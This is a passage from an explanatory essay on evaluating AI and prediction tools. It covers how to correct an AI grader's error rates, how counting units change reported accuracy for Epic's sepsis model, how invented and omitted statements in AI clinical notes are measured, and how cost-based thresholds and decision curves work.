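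A modest amount of human labelling can improve a grader. Buckley and colleagues trained a small open model on between two and 46 physician-scored cases per task. On three of the five tasks, the model agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. GitHub suggests letting a grader handle clear, low-risk cases while people review the uncertain, disputed or high-impact ones. People should also check a sample of the grader's high-confidence scores, because these can still be systematically wrong.

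### Correcting a grader's count

If evaluators know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its totals without correcting individual labels. The standard method comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease. The observed rate is a mixture of real cases that the test catches and healthy people whom it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives:

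true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When an AI grades the flags, the correction uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which evaluators measure on items that people have also labelled. Suppose a grader reviews the company's 585 flags and correctly classifies 90% of the real reports and 90% of the harmless messages. It accepts 81 of the 90 true flags and about 50 of the 495 false ones, which gives the tool an estimated precision of 22.3%. The correction gives (0.223 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 15.4%, which is the tool's true precision.

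The same grader is almost useless for counting misses. It would mark about 950 of the 9,415 unflagged messages as fault reports, nearly all of them wrongly. The correction would still recover the ten real misses if the grader's specificity were exactly the 90% that the company measured. But if the true specificity were 91%, the corrected count would be about minus 108. If it were 89%, the count would be about 128, and the tool's estimated sensitivity would drop to 41%.

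Corrections matter most when the observed rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The grader's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. With those rates, the formula corrects an observed 5% to about 2% but leaves an observed 20% almost unchanged.

The formula can fail in several ways:

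- **The grader is barely better than guessing.** The denominator is then close to zero, so small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the result.
- **The result is impossible.** As the Bristol Vaccine Centre notes in a software guide, this happens when the observed rate lies outside the range from 1 − specificity to sensitivity. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of specificity rested on only three human labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero.
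- **The grader flags nothing.** The correction then gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. This is what happened with the check on the ordering assistant, although people had found 23 defects.
- **The error rates come from another system's outputs.** Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. The graders judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and using the same error rates for both led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

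### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects a grader's average directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the method for averages and other statistics. For an average, it works like this:

estimate = average AI label on all items + average of (human label − AI label) on the items that people checked

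Suppose the grader reviews 5,850 flags from ten weeks and accepts 22.3% of them. Staff label a random 300 of those flags and accept 15%, while the grader accepts 22% of the same 300, so the grader's rate is seven points too high. Subtracting seven points from 22.3% gives an estimated precision of 15.3%.

How much this helps depends on the grader's accuracy. A grader that is right 90% of the time gives a margin of error of about 3.7 points in this example, only slightly better than the 4.1 points from the 300 human labels alone. One that is right 97% of the time would reduce the margin to about 2.2 points. Without a grader, the company would need over 1,000 human labels to get a margin that small.

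People have to label a random sample. If they do, a bad grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) supports this with simulations of a related method. The estimates stayed valid even when all the AI graders made the same mistakes, because people checked a random share of the items.

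The choice between the two corrections depends on where the human labels come from. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when people label a random part of the same data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if real cases are more or less common in the human-labelled set than in the data the evaluators care about. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that situation, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both sets. They may not be if the human-labelled set contains mostly clear-cut cases, since graders are subject to spectrum bias too.

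A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), gives the AI labels less weight when they agree poorly with the human ones. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is guaranteed to improve on using the human labels alone only for large samples, although its developers said it always does. With few human labels, the method can't reliably estimate how much weight the AI labels deserve. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between the two sets of labels exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That is about 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.10 with 100.

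## What is counted as one error

Even if every message is labeled correctly, the company has to decide what to count as one error. Suppose a customer sends five messages about the same hot charger and the tool flags only the last one. The tool has made four errors if the company counts messages and none if it counts customers, although the warning may have come days late. The company faces the same choice with false alarms, because staff may have to do five checks or just one when the tool wrongly flags five messages from one customer.

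The choice matters much more for hospital software that scores the same patient every few minutes. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the medical-records system that Epic sells to hospitals. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Researchers have reported AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.94 across its two versions. The second version is better, but much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

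### The first version

Epic told customers that version 1 of its sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the 6,971 flagged stays, 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%.

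Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

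The model's inputs also included antibiotics. A doctor who orders them already suspects an infection, so a risk score that rises afterwards may be correct but comes too late to help. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that measured this effect. The AUROC was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay, 0.62 using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The 0.62 is close to the 0.63 from 2021, so the two studies agree when they count similar scores.

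Epic replied, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that clinicians recognise many septic patients themselves and that the model is meant to find the harder cases. Epic said the model could have helped 183 patients with sepsis in the 2021 data, whom it had flagged and who did not get antibiotics in time. But if only these patients count as correct flags, precision falls from 12% to 2.6%.

Epic also objected that the study had set a low threshold, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That threshold was a score of 6, which *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes as Epic's own recommendation.

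Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, where the alert appeared in 7,183. About 31% of those patients had sepsis at some point in their visit, but fewer than 8% developed it within six hours of the alert. The higher figure is too generous because in half of those cases sepsis had begun before the alert. The lower figure is harsh because it counts the alerts for the other 1,703 patients with sepsis as false alarms, which would include an alert that came seven hours early.

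Repeated alerts make the count even worse. If Michigan's staff had responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have evaluated about eight patients to find one with sepsis. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15, but the study's own counts support eight.) If they had responded every time the score passed the threshold, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours. So many false alarms are likely to cause alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

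### Version 2 in four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of visits with sepsis.

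| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC, by visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision, by visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Precision, by prediction: sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Precision, by prediction: sepsis within 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
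| Precision, by prediction: sepsis later in the stay | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients and at the same sensitivity, version 1 had a precision of only 7% to 14%. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, version 2 still had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90.

Precision fell from 13–26% when counted by visit to 2–4% when counted by prediction with a four-hour limit. The time limit caused most of this drop, as the last row of the table shows. When a prediction counted as correct if sepsis occurred at any later point in the stay, precision at three of the four sites was at least as high as it was by visit. Counting predictions instead of visits made a large difference by itself only at Emory.

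Sensitivity also changed with the unit. A visit counts as caught if any score before sepsis passed the threshold. When each prediction is counted separately, between 25% and 44% of those in the last four hours passed.

A score of 30 would trigger an alert at the hospitals in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold.

The 60% figure leaves out some patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded people who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model gave advance warning in at most about 42% of cases there. The tumour detector's sensitivity dropped in a similar way once the blurred scans were counted.

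### Which patients and which definition

The AUROC also depends on which patients count as the harmless group. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 in silent mode on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in one health system. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall, but in about two thirds of the visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75.

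This is spectrum bias again, and it may also explain part of the difference between Wong and colleagues' sites, since the hospitals in Michigan and Oregon treat more complex cases. An earlier nine-hospital study of version 1 similarly found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple conditions were more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

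Dutta and colleagues then compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Precision at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the results in any row of the table. The definition with the highest AUROC did not have the highest precision, largely because Sepsis-3 yielded more than twice as many cases as SEP-1.

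Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results mostly support this, but under Sepsis-3 the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

Like many labels from hospital records, all these definitions are also limited because they depend on what doctors did. Sepsis-3, for example, requires that a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model correctly flags a patient whose sepsis nobody ever treats, the flag counts as a false alarm.

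### By patient or by prediction

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two units using version 2's scores from 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston. The model ran there in silent mode with a threshold of 25. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays.

To count by patient, they took one score from each stay. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. To count by prediction, they checked every hour from the second hour after admission, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and recording whether sepsis began in the next eight.

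Counted by patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. Counted by prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24. Several things contribute to the gap:

- **Repeated flags.** A patient whose score stays high for a day without sepsis counts as one false alarm by patient and as many by prediction.
- **Discarded false alarms.** The patient count ignores any flag more than eight hours before sepsis. It can do this only because the evaluators already know when sepsis began, which a nurse doesn't.
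- **Short stays.** Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. The median stay for patients with sepsis was almost seven days.
- **Comparison hour by hour.** Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each hour of the stay and then averaged. The model therefore gets no credit for giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

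The last point may help explain why other studies found higher per-prediction AUROCs. Dutta and colleagues measured 0.84 with the same eight-hour limit, and Wong and colleagues measured 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Both also tested versions that the hospitals had tuned on their own patients. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version, so their 0.62 is probably too low an estimate for a hospital that has tuned the model.

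### Muted alerts

Many hospitals let staff mute a patient's alerts for a while after one appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC by prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Two invented patients show how muting can do this. The software checks both every hour, and a flag is correct if sepsis begins within eight hours. Patient A never develops sepsis but has a high score at all ten checks from 8 am to 5 pm. Patient B has a high score at 8 am and again at 2, 3 and 4 pm, and develops sepsis at 5 pm. B's first flag comes nine hours before sepsis, so it counts as wrong.

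| What counts as one flag | Correct | Wrong | Precision | First correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient | 1 | 1 | 50% | 3 hours before sepsis |
| An hourly check | 3 | 11 | 21% | 3 hours before sepsis |
| An alert, with 8 hours' muting | 1 | 3 | 25% | 1 hour before sepsis |

Muting reduces 14 flags to four, which staff would welcome. But B's early flag also silences the alerts at 2 and 3 pm, and the evaluation then counts those hours as misses. Tuttle and colleagues point out that early false alarms are common among patients who later develop sepsis. Muting therefore often hides the alerts that matter most.

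The fall to 0.53 may still exaggerate the harm. A nurse who examined Patient B at 8 am might have watched them more closely for the rest of the day, and an evaluation with an eight-hour limit does not count that. Wong and colleagues also simulated eight hours of muting, which substantially reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low.

### Choosing the unit

The right unit depends on what staff do with a flag. If a hospital uses it once, to put a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, counting by patient makes sense. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would then evaluate about four to eight patients for each case of sepsis. If a nurse has to respond every time the score is high, counting by prediction is closer to the nurse's work. Staff would then do 21 to 35 evaluations for each case of sepsis within the next 12 hours.

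A count by patient can hide a heavy workload and gives credit for warnings that may come too early or too late to use. A count by prediction depends on the time limit, which evaluators choose, and many of its false positives may never appear on screen as separate alerts. Tuttle and colleagues recommend reporting both. A hospital that has already decided how its alerts will work could do better by counting the alerts that reach a person after muting and the patients with sepsis for whom at least one alert arrived early enough to act on.

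### False statements and omissions

Tools that write text make the same two kinds of error as tools that flag items. A statement that the source material doesn't support is a false positive, and an important fact that the text leaves out is a false negative. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, draw this comparison for clinical tools but acknowledge that it is imperfect, because a paragraph can be wrong in several ways at once. *Beyond Precision* (2026) defines the matching measures. Factual precision is the share of a text's statements that the evidence supports, and factual recall is how fully the text covers the relevant facts.

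In an invented consultation, a patient has had a cough for three weeks, takes metformin, is allergic to penicillin and gave up smoking last year. The patient also mentions working in a bakery, and the doctor orders a chest X-ray. An AI tool then drafts this note:

| Statement in the note | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Cough for three weeks | Supported |
| Takes metformin | Supported |
| Works in a bakery | Supported |
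| Has never smoked | Contradicted |
| Chest X-ray ordered | Supported |
| Return in two weeks | Unsupported: nobody mentioned it |

Two of the six statements are false positives, so factual precision is 67%. If only contradictions count as errors, it is 83%. If the doctor considers everything except the bakery important, the note contains three of the five important facts, so factual recall is 60%. It omits the allergy and the patient's history of smoking, so the mistake about smoking counts as both a false statement and an omission. If the unit is the whole document, the error rate is 100%, because the only note contains errors.

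Precision alone is easy to improve by leaving things out. If the tool deleted everything except the cough, its factual precision would be 100% and its recall 20%. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model that drops difficult statements scores better while conveying less.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports errors both by statement and by answer for legal tools that search documents before they reply. It also gives a strict version of each rate that counts only contradictions. The two units can disagree about which tool is better, because one answer may contain many false statements. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gives an example from 40 answers to questions about a set of documents:

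| Tool | Answers with an invention | Inventions per faulty answer | Inventions per answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT | 6 of 15 (40%) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 | 0.4 |

If we count answers that contain at least one invention, Gemini and ChatGPT have the same error rate, which is three times NotebookLM's. If we count individual inventions, ChatGPT is much closer to NotebookLM than to Gemini. There are too few answers for either ranking to be reliable, but we would still have to choose what to count with a larger sample. Counting answers makes sense for someone who discards any answer with an error, while counting inventions makes sense for someone who corrects each error by hand.

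### Errors in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured both kinds of error in 450 notes. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of 25 mock consultations, under 18 different set-ups. Two doctors checked every sentence in each note against the transcript, and every sentence in the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

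| | Unsupported sentences | Omitted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

In an average note, omissions outnumbered inventions by nine to one. The published omission rate is only a little more than twice the invention rate because omissions were divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts and inventions by the number in the notes. The transcripts contained almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

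Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely than omissions to harm patients, because a larger share of inventions were major. This is true when comparing one invention with one omission, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one.

The omission rate of 3.45% is a share of all transcript sentences, many of which are greetings, repetition and small talk that a note should leave out. The share of important sentences missed is therefore higher. If only one transcript sentence in five mattered, the notes would have missed about 17% of the important ones.

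The 1.47% rate is per sentence, and a note had 29 sentences on average. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing an invention, about 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹). The actual share was probably lower because the errors clustered. One set-up, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing, produced 54 of the 191 inventions.

The averages therefore cover a series of experiments, some of them unsuccessful, and a finished product could do much better. The set-up that did best on omissions had no major omissions and two major inventions in 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions, though studies may differ in what they count as an error.

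The choice of unit makes published rates hard to compare. *CARE* (2026) cites omission rates for medical summaries from 3–4% to 47%. The low figure is the share of transcript sentences omitted in Asgari and colleagues' study, and the high one comes from counting by patient visit. Asgari and colleagues found 3.8 omissions per note, so their rate by note could easily have exceeded 47%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6% for inventions.

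When errors are counted by document, the rate can also be high even if most of the errors are minor. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found invented details and omissions in AI summaries of 100 emergency visits, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Some evaluators therefore record severity as well. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

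### Why omissions are harder to find

Roberts and colleagues argue that missed information will limit clinical AI tools more than invented information. A patient's record is often too long for a model to read in full, so many tools first search it for relevant parts. If the search misses a document, the model can't use the facts in it. Even when the search succeeds, the model may leave an important fact out of its answer.

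A clinician can check a suspicious statement by following a link to its source, although many don't. An omission has no link to follow, so the only complete check is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. People also seem to think less about omissions. All eight clinicians Roberts had interviewed for another study raised inventions as a concern, but none had given serious thought to omissions until Roberts asked.

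Roberts and colleagues argue convincingly that omissions are harder to notice. Their forecast that omissions will become the main limit is less certain, because it assumes that search will keep improving more slowly than language models. As evidence, they cite a 2020 contest for searching Covid-19 research, in which a basic system from the 1960s won the first round. But newer systems were clearly better by the third round, once their developers had data to tune them. Models that can read longer records will also depend less on search, as Roberts and colleagues accept. They know of no large study that measures the effects of omissions in clinical tools.

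Asgari and colleagues' results support part of the argument, since major omissions were more common than major inventions even though the model received the whole transcript. But omissions aren't more common in every task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a tool that recorded medication histories from video. The tool got 36 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong and left out ten. Evaluators had a fixed list of what the tool should record, so they could measure both kinds of error against the same total and easily spot omissions.

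For free text, evaluators can create such a list themselves by writing down the separate facts that a perfect summary would contain. An assessor then marks which ones appear. Roberts and colleagues recommend this approach because it measures recall as well as precision. However, it is slow, and the score depends on which facts the evaluators thought were important.

### When there are no true negatives

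Specificity requires a count of harmless items that the tool left alone. Written text has no such count, because nobody can list all the false statements that a note doesn't contain. The same is true of AI tools that comment on possible bugs in code. Suppose a programmer changes 400 lines in ten functions, and the tool comments on one line in each of five functions. Two comments identify real bugs and three are wrong.

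| What counts as one item | Harmless items | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line | 398 | 3 | 0.8% |
| A function | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |

Both rates describe the same review, and a vendor could lower the first one further just by testing on longer changes. Axelsson had similar difficulty deciding how many log records make up one event. AUROC doesn't avoid this problem, because it also requires a set of harmless items to compare with the real cases.

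The number of false comments per review avoids the problem. In this example it is three, whichever unit the evaluator uses, and it reflects how much the programmer has to read because of the tool's mistakes. Since this number doesn't include missed bugs, evaluators also need to report how many known bugs the tool finds.

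## Setting a threshold from the cost of each error

How cautious a tool should be depends on the cost of a false flag and the cost of a miss, so counting these errors isn't enough to decide. A company that can estimate both costs can calculate where the threshold should be.

### The rule

Suppose a tool estimates that a message has a probability p of reporting a real fault. Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN. If the tool flags the message, the flag will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the tool leaves the message alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which is the same as:

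p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule for machine learning. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false flag, the cut-off is 10%, so the tool should flag many messages that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

A cut-off of 50% makes sense only when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. The popular machine-learning library scikit-learn uses this cut-off by default, although its own guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, warns that it is probably not the best choice.

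The cost of a miss is only the harm that a flag would have prevented. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Only patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10% should take it, because at a 10% risk the drug prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, the same share that it harms. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the cut-off would fall to 5%.

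Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. If the customer-message company counts a missed report as $500 lost and a caught one as $500 saved, it counts the same money twice and sets its cut-off too low.

### A worked example

Suppose a missed fault report costs the company an average of $500 in damage and refunds, and a false flag costs $5 of staff time. The cut-off is 5 ÷ 505, or about 1%. Without the tool, the company would miss all 100 reports in a week, which would cost $50,000. If the tool works as tested, the company pays $5,000 for ten misses and $2,475 for 495 false flags. The tool saves the company $42,525 a week, ignoring the cost of handling correct flags.

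Now suppose that each flag halts a shipment, so a false one costs $200. The cut-off rises to 28.6%. The tool's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged and it still prevents $45,000 of damage a week, but its false flags cost $99,000, so the company loses $54,000 a week.

At the error rates from the clean test, the tool breaks even when a false flag costs about $91 (45,000 ÷ 495). At the error rates for noisy messages, it breaks even at about $40. If a false flag costs $60, a company relying on the clean test would expect to gain $15,300 a week but would lose $19,400 a week in use.

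Ignoring the cost of correct flags makes little difference when a flag costs $5, but it matters more when a flag costs $200. If halting a shipment costs $200 whether or not the fault is real, catching a real fault saves only $300 of the $500 that missing it would cost. Counting that cost raises the cut-off for flagging from 28.6% to 40%.

### Flags that don't pay

A tool can make money overall while many of its flags lose money. Suppose the 585 flags fall into four groups, and the tool's estimate of the chance of a real fault is right for each group:

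| Chance of a real fault | Real reports | False flags | Gain if a false flag costs $5 | $20 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 12 | $23,940 | $23,760 | $21,600 |
| 32% | 24 | 51 | $11,745 | $10,980 | $1,800 |
| 10% | 15 | 135 | $6,825 | $4,800 | −$19,500 |
| 1% | 3 | 297 | $15 | −$4,440 | −$57,900 |
| **All flags** | **90** | **495** | **$42,525** | **$35,100** | **−$54,000** |

When a false flag costs $20, the cut-off is 3.8%. The tool's average precision of 15.4% is well above that, and the tool gains the company $35,100 a week. But more than half of its flags are in the bottom group, and the company would gain another $4,440 by dropping them. If a false flag costs $200, the tool loses $54,000 when the company keeps every flag, but gains $23,400 if the company raises the threshold to keep only the top two groups.

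The same thing happens in hospital data. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, tested models that predict which intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. Flagging the 10 highest-risk patients in every 100 caught 52% of the deaths, with a precision of 55%. Catching 90% of the deaths required flagging 37 in every 100, with a precision of 26%. By subtraction, only about 15% of the extra 27 flags were correct. A hospital with a cut-off of 20% might accept all 37 flags because their overall precision is above it, but most of the extra 27 would not be worth raising.

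### What the rule assumes

The tool's probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning about 10% of the messages it scores at 10% report a fault. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. As Vickers and colleagues point out, dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten would leave AUROC unchanged. But a patient with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that it was 4%, and might decide against a biopsy.

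Scores are often badly calibrated when a developer trained the tool on a balanced set. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, p ÷ (1 − p). If half of the training messages reported a fault but only 1% of real messages do, the company divides the odds by 99. A score of 50% then corresponds to a real probability of 1%, and a message needs a score of about 97.5% to reach the 28.6% cut-off. The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, so it won't fix scores that are wrong because the messages are noisy.

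The simple rule also assumes that costs are the same for every item, as Ling and Sheng (2008) state in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. When costs vary, each item needs its own cut-off. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while refusing a legitimate one loses a 2% fee and costs another $20 because it annoys the customer. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%.

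Finally, the rule treats each decision as independent. If a customer sends five messages about one charger and staff have read the first, missing the other four does little harm. Each false flag may also do more harm when there are so many that staff respond less to valid ones.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a way to compare tools across a range of cut-offs. It uses a measure called net benefit:

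net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

The weight w is the odds at the cut-off, which equal C_FP ÷ C_FN by the rule above, so w converts false flags into the same units as correct ones. When a false flag costs $5 and a miss costs $500, w is 0.01, and the message tool's net benefit is 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.0085. In a week of 10,000 messages, that is equivalent to catching about 85 reports with no false flags. Multiplying the unrounded number of reports by $500 gives the same $42,525 as before.

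A decision curve plots net benefit against the cut-off for each tool, for flagging everything, and for flagging nothing, which always has a net benefit of zero. The table gives some points on the curves for the message tool, with net benefit in equivalent reports caught per week.

| Cost of a false flag | Cut-off | Flag everything | Tool as tested | Tool with noisy messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
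| $0.50 | 0.1% | 90.1 | 89.5 | 79.0 |
| $5 | 1% | 1.0 | 85.1 | 70.1 |
| $50 | 9.1% | −890 | 40.5 | −19.0 |
| $200 | 28.6% | −3,860 | −108 | −316 |

If a false flag costs less than about $0.53, the company should read every message instead of using the tool. If it costs more than about $91, flagging nothing would be better than using all the tool's flags. These limits correspond to cut-offs of 0.1% and 15.4%, the shares of real reports among the unflagged and flagged messages. The table keeps the same flags in every row, but a tool with calibrated scores could flag fewer messages as false flags became more expensive, so its curve would fall less steeply.

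Comparing a tool with these simple policies can show that the tool does harm. Vickers and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model that was worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because the model underestimated the risk of cancer. They also warn against choosing a cut-off by finding where on the curve a tool does well. Evaluators should first decide which cut-offs are reasonable, given the harms, and then check whether the tool is useful at those cut-offs.

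Many evaluations leave this step out. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that few studies included decision curves. In a large national comparison that included them, the new models had only a modest advantage over the established risk score.

### When staff can't review every flag

The rule may flag more cases than staff can review. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, distinguish independent decisions from those that share a fixed quota, such as a limited number of intensive-care beds. With a quota, flagging one patient can mean leaving out another, so how the tool ranks patients matters more than a fixed cut-off.

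Suppose the company's staff can open only 200 of the 585 flags each week. If they open flags in order of arrival, they will find about 31 real reports. If they start with the highest scores, they will open all 135 flags in the top two groups and 65 from the 10% group, and will find about 78 real reports. If a false flag costs $5, the first method gains about $14,500 a week and the second about $38,600. The next flag in the queue would be worth about $45 on average, so the company should pay for more reviewing time if it costs less than $45 per flag.

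Hospitals can sometimes add capacity at extra expense. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculated how much net benefit remains when a hospital has, for example, only three intensive-care beds. Letting the hospital convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovered some of the lost benefit. False positives carried a higher penalty for those beds, so a patient needed a higher estimated risk to get one.

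### Asking before acting

A tool doesn't have to choose between flagging a message and ignoring it. It can abstain and pass the decision to a person, or ask the customer for more information. Suppose staff can phone the customer for $10 before halting a $200 shipment, and the call always settles whether the fault is real. A call is worthwhile if ignoring the message and halting the shipment would both cost more than $10 on average. This gives three tiers:

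| Chance of a real fault | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Leave the message alone |
| 2% to 95% | Phone the customer |
| Above 95% | Halt the shipment immediately |

In the example with four groups, staff would phone about the 285 messages in the top three groups, at a cost of $2,850. They would find 87 real reports and prevent $43,500 of damage, for a gain of $40,650 a week. Without the calls, the company could gain at most $23,400. The advantage of calling would be smaller if customers didn't answer or if chargers caught fire while staff were trying to reach them.

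### When nobody knows the costs

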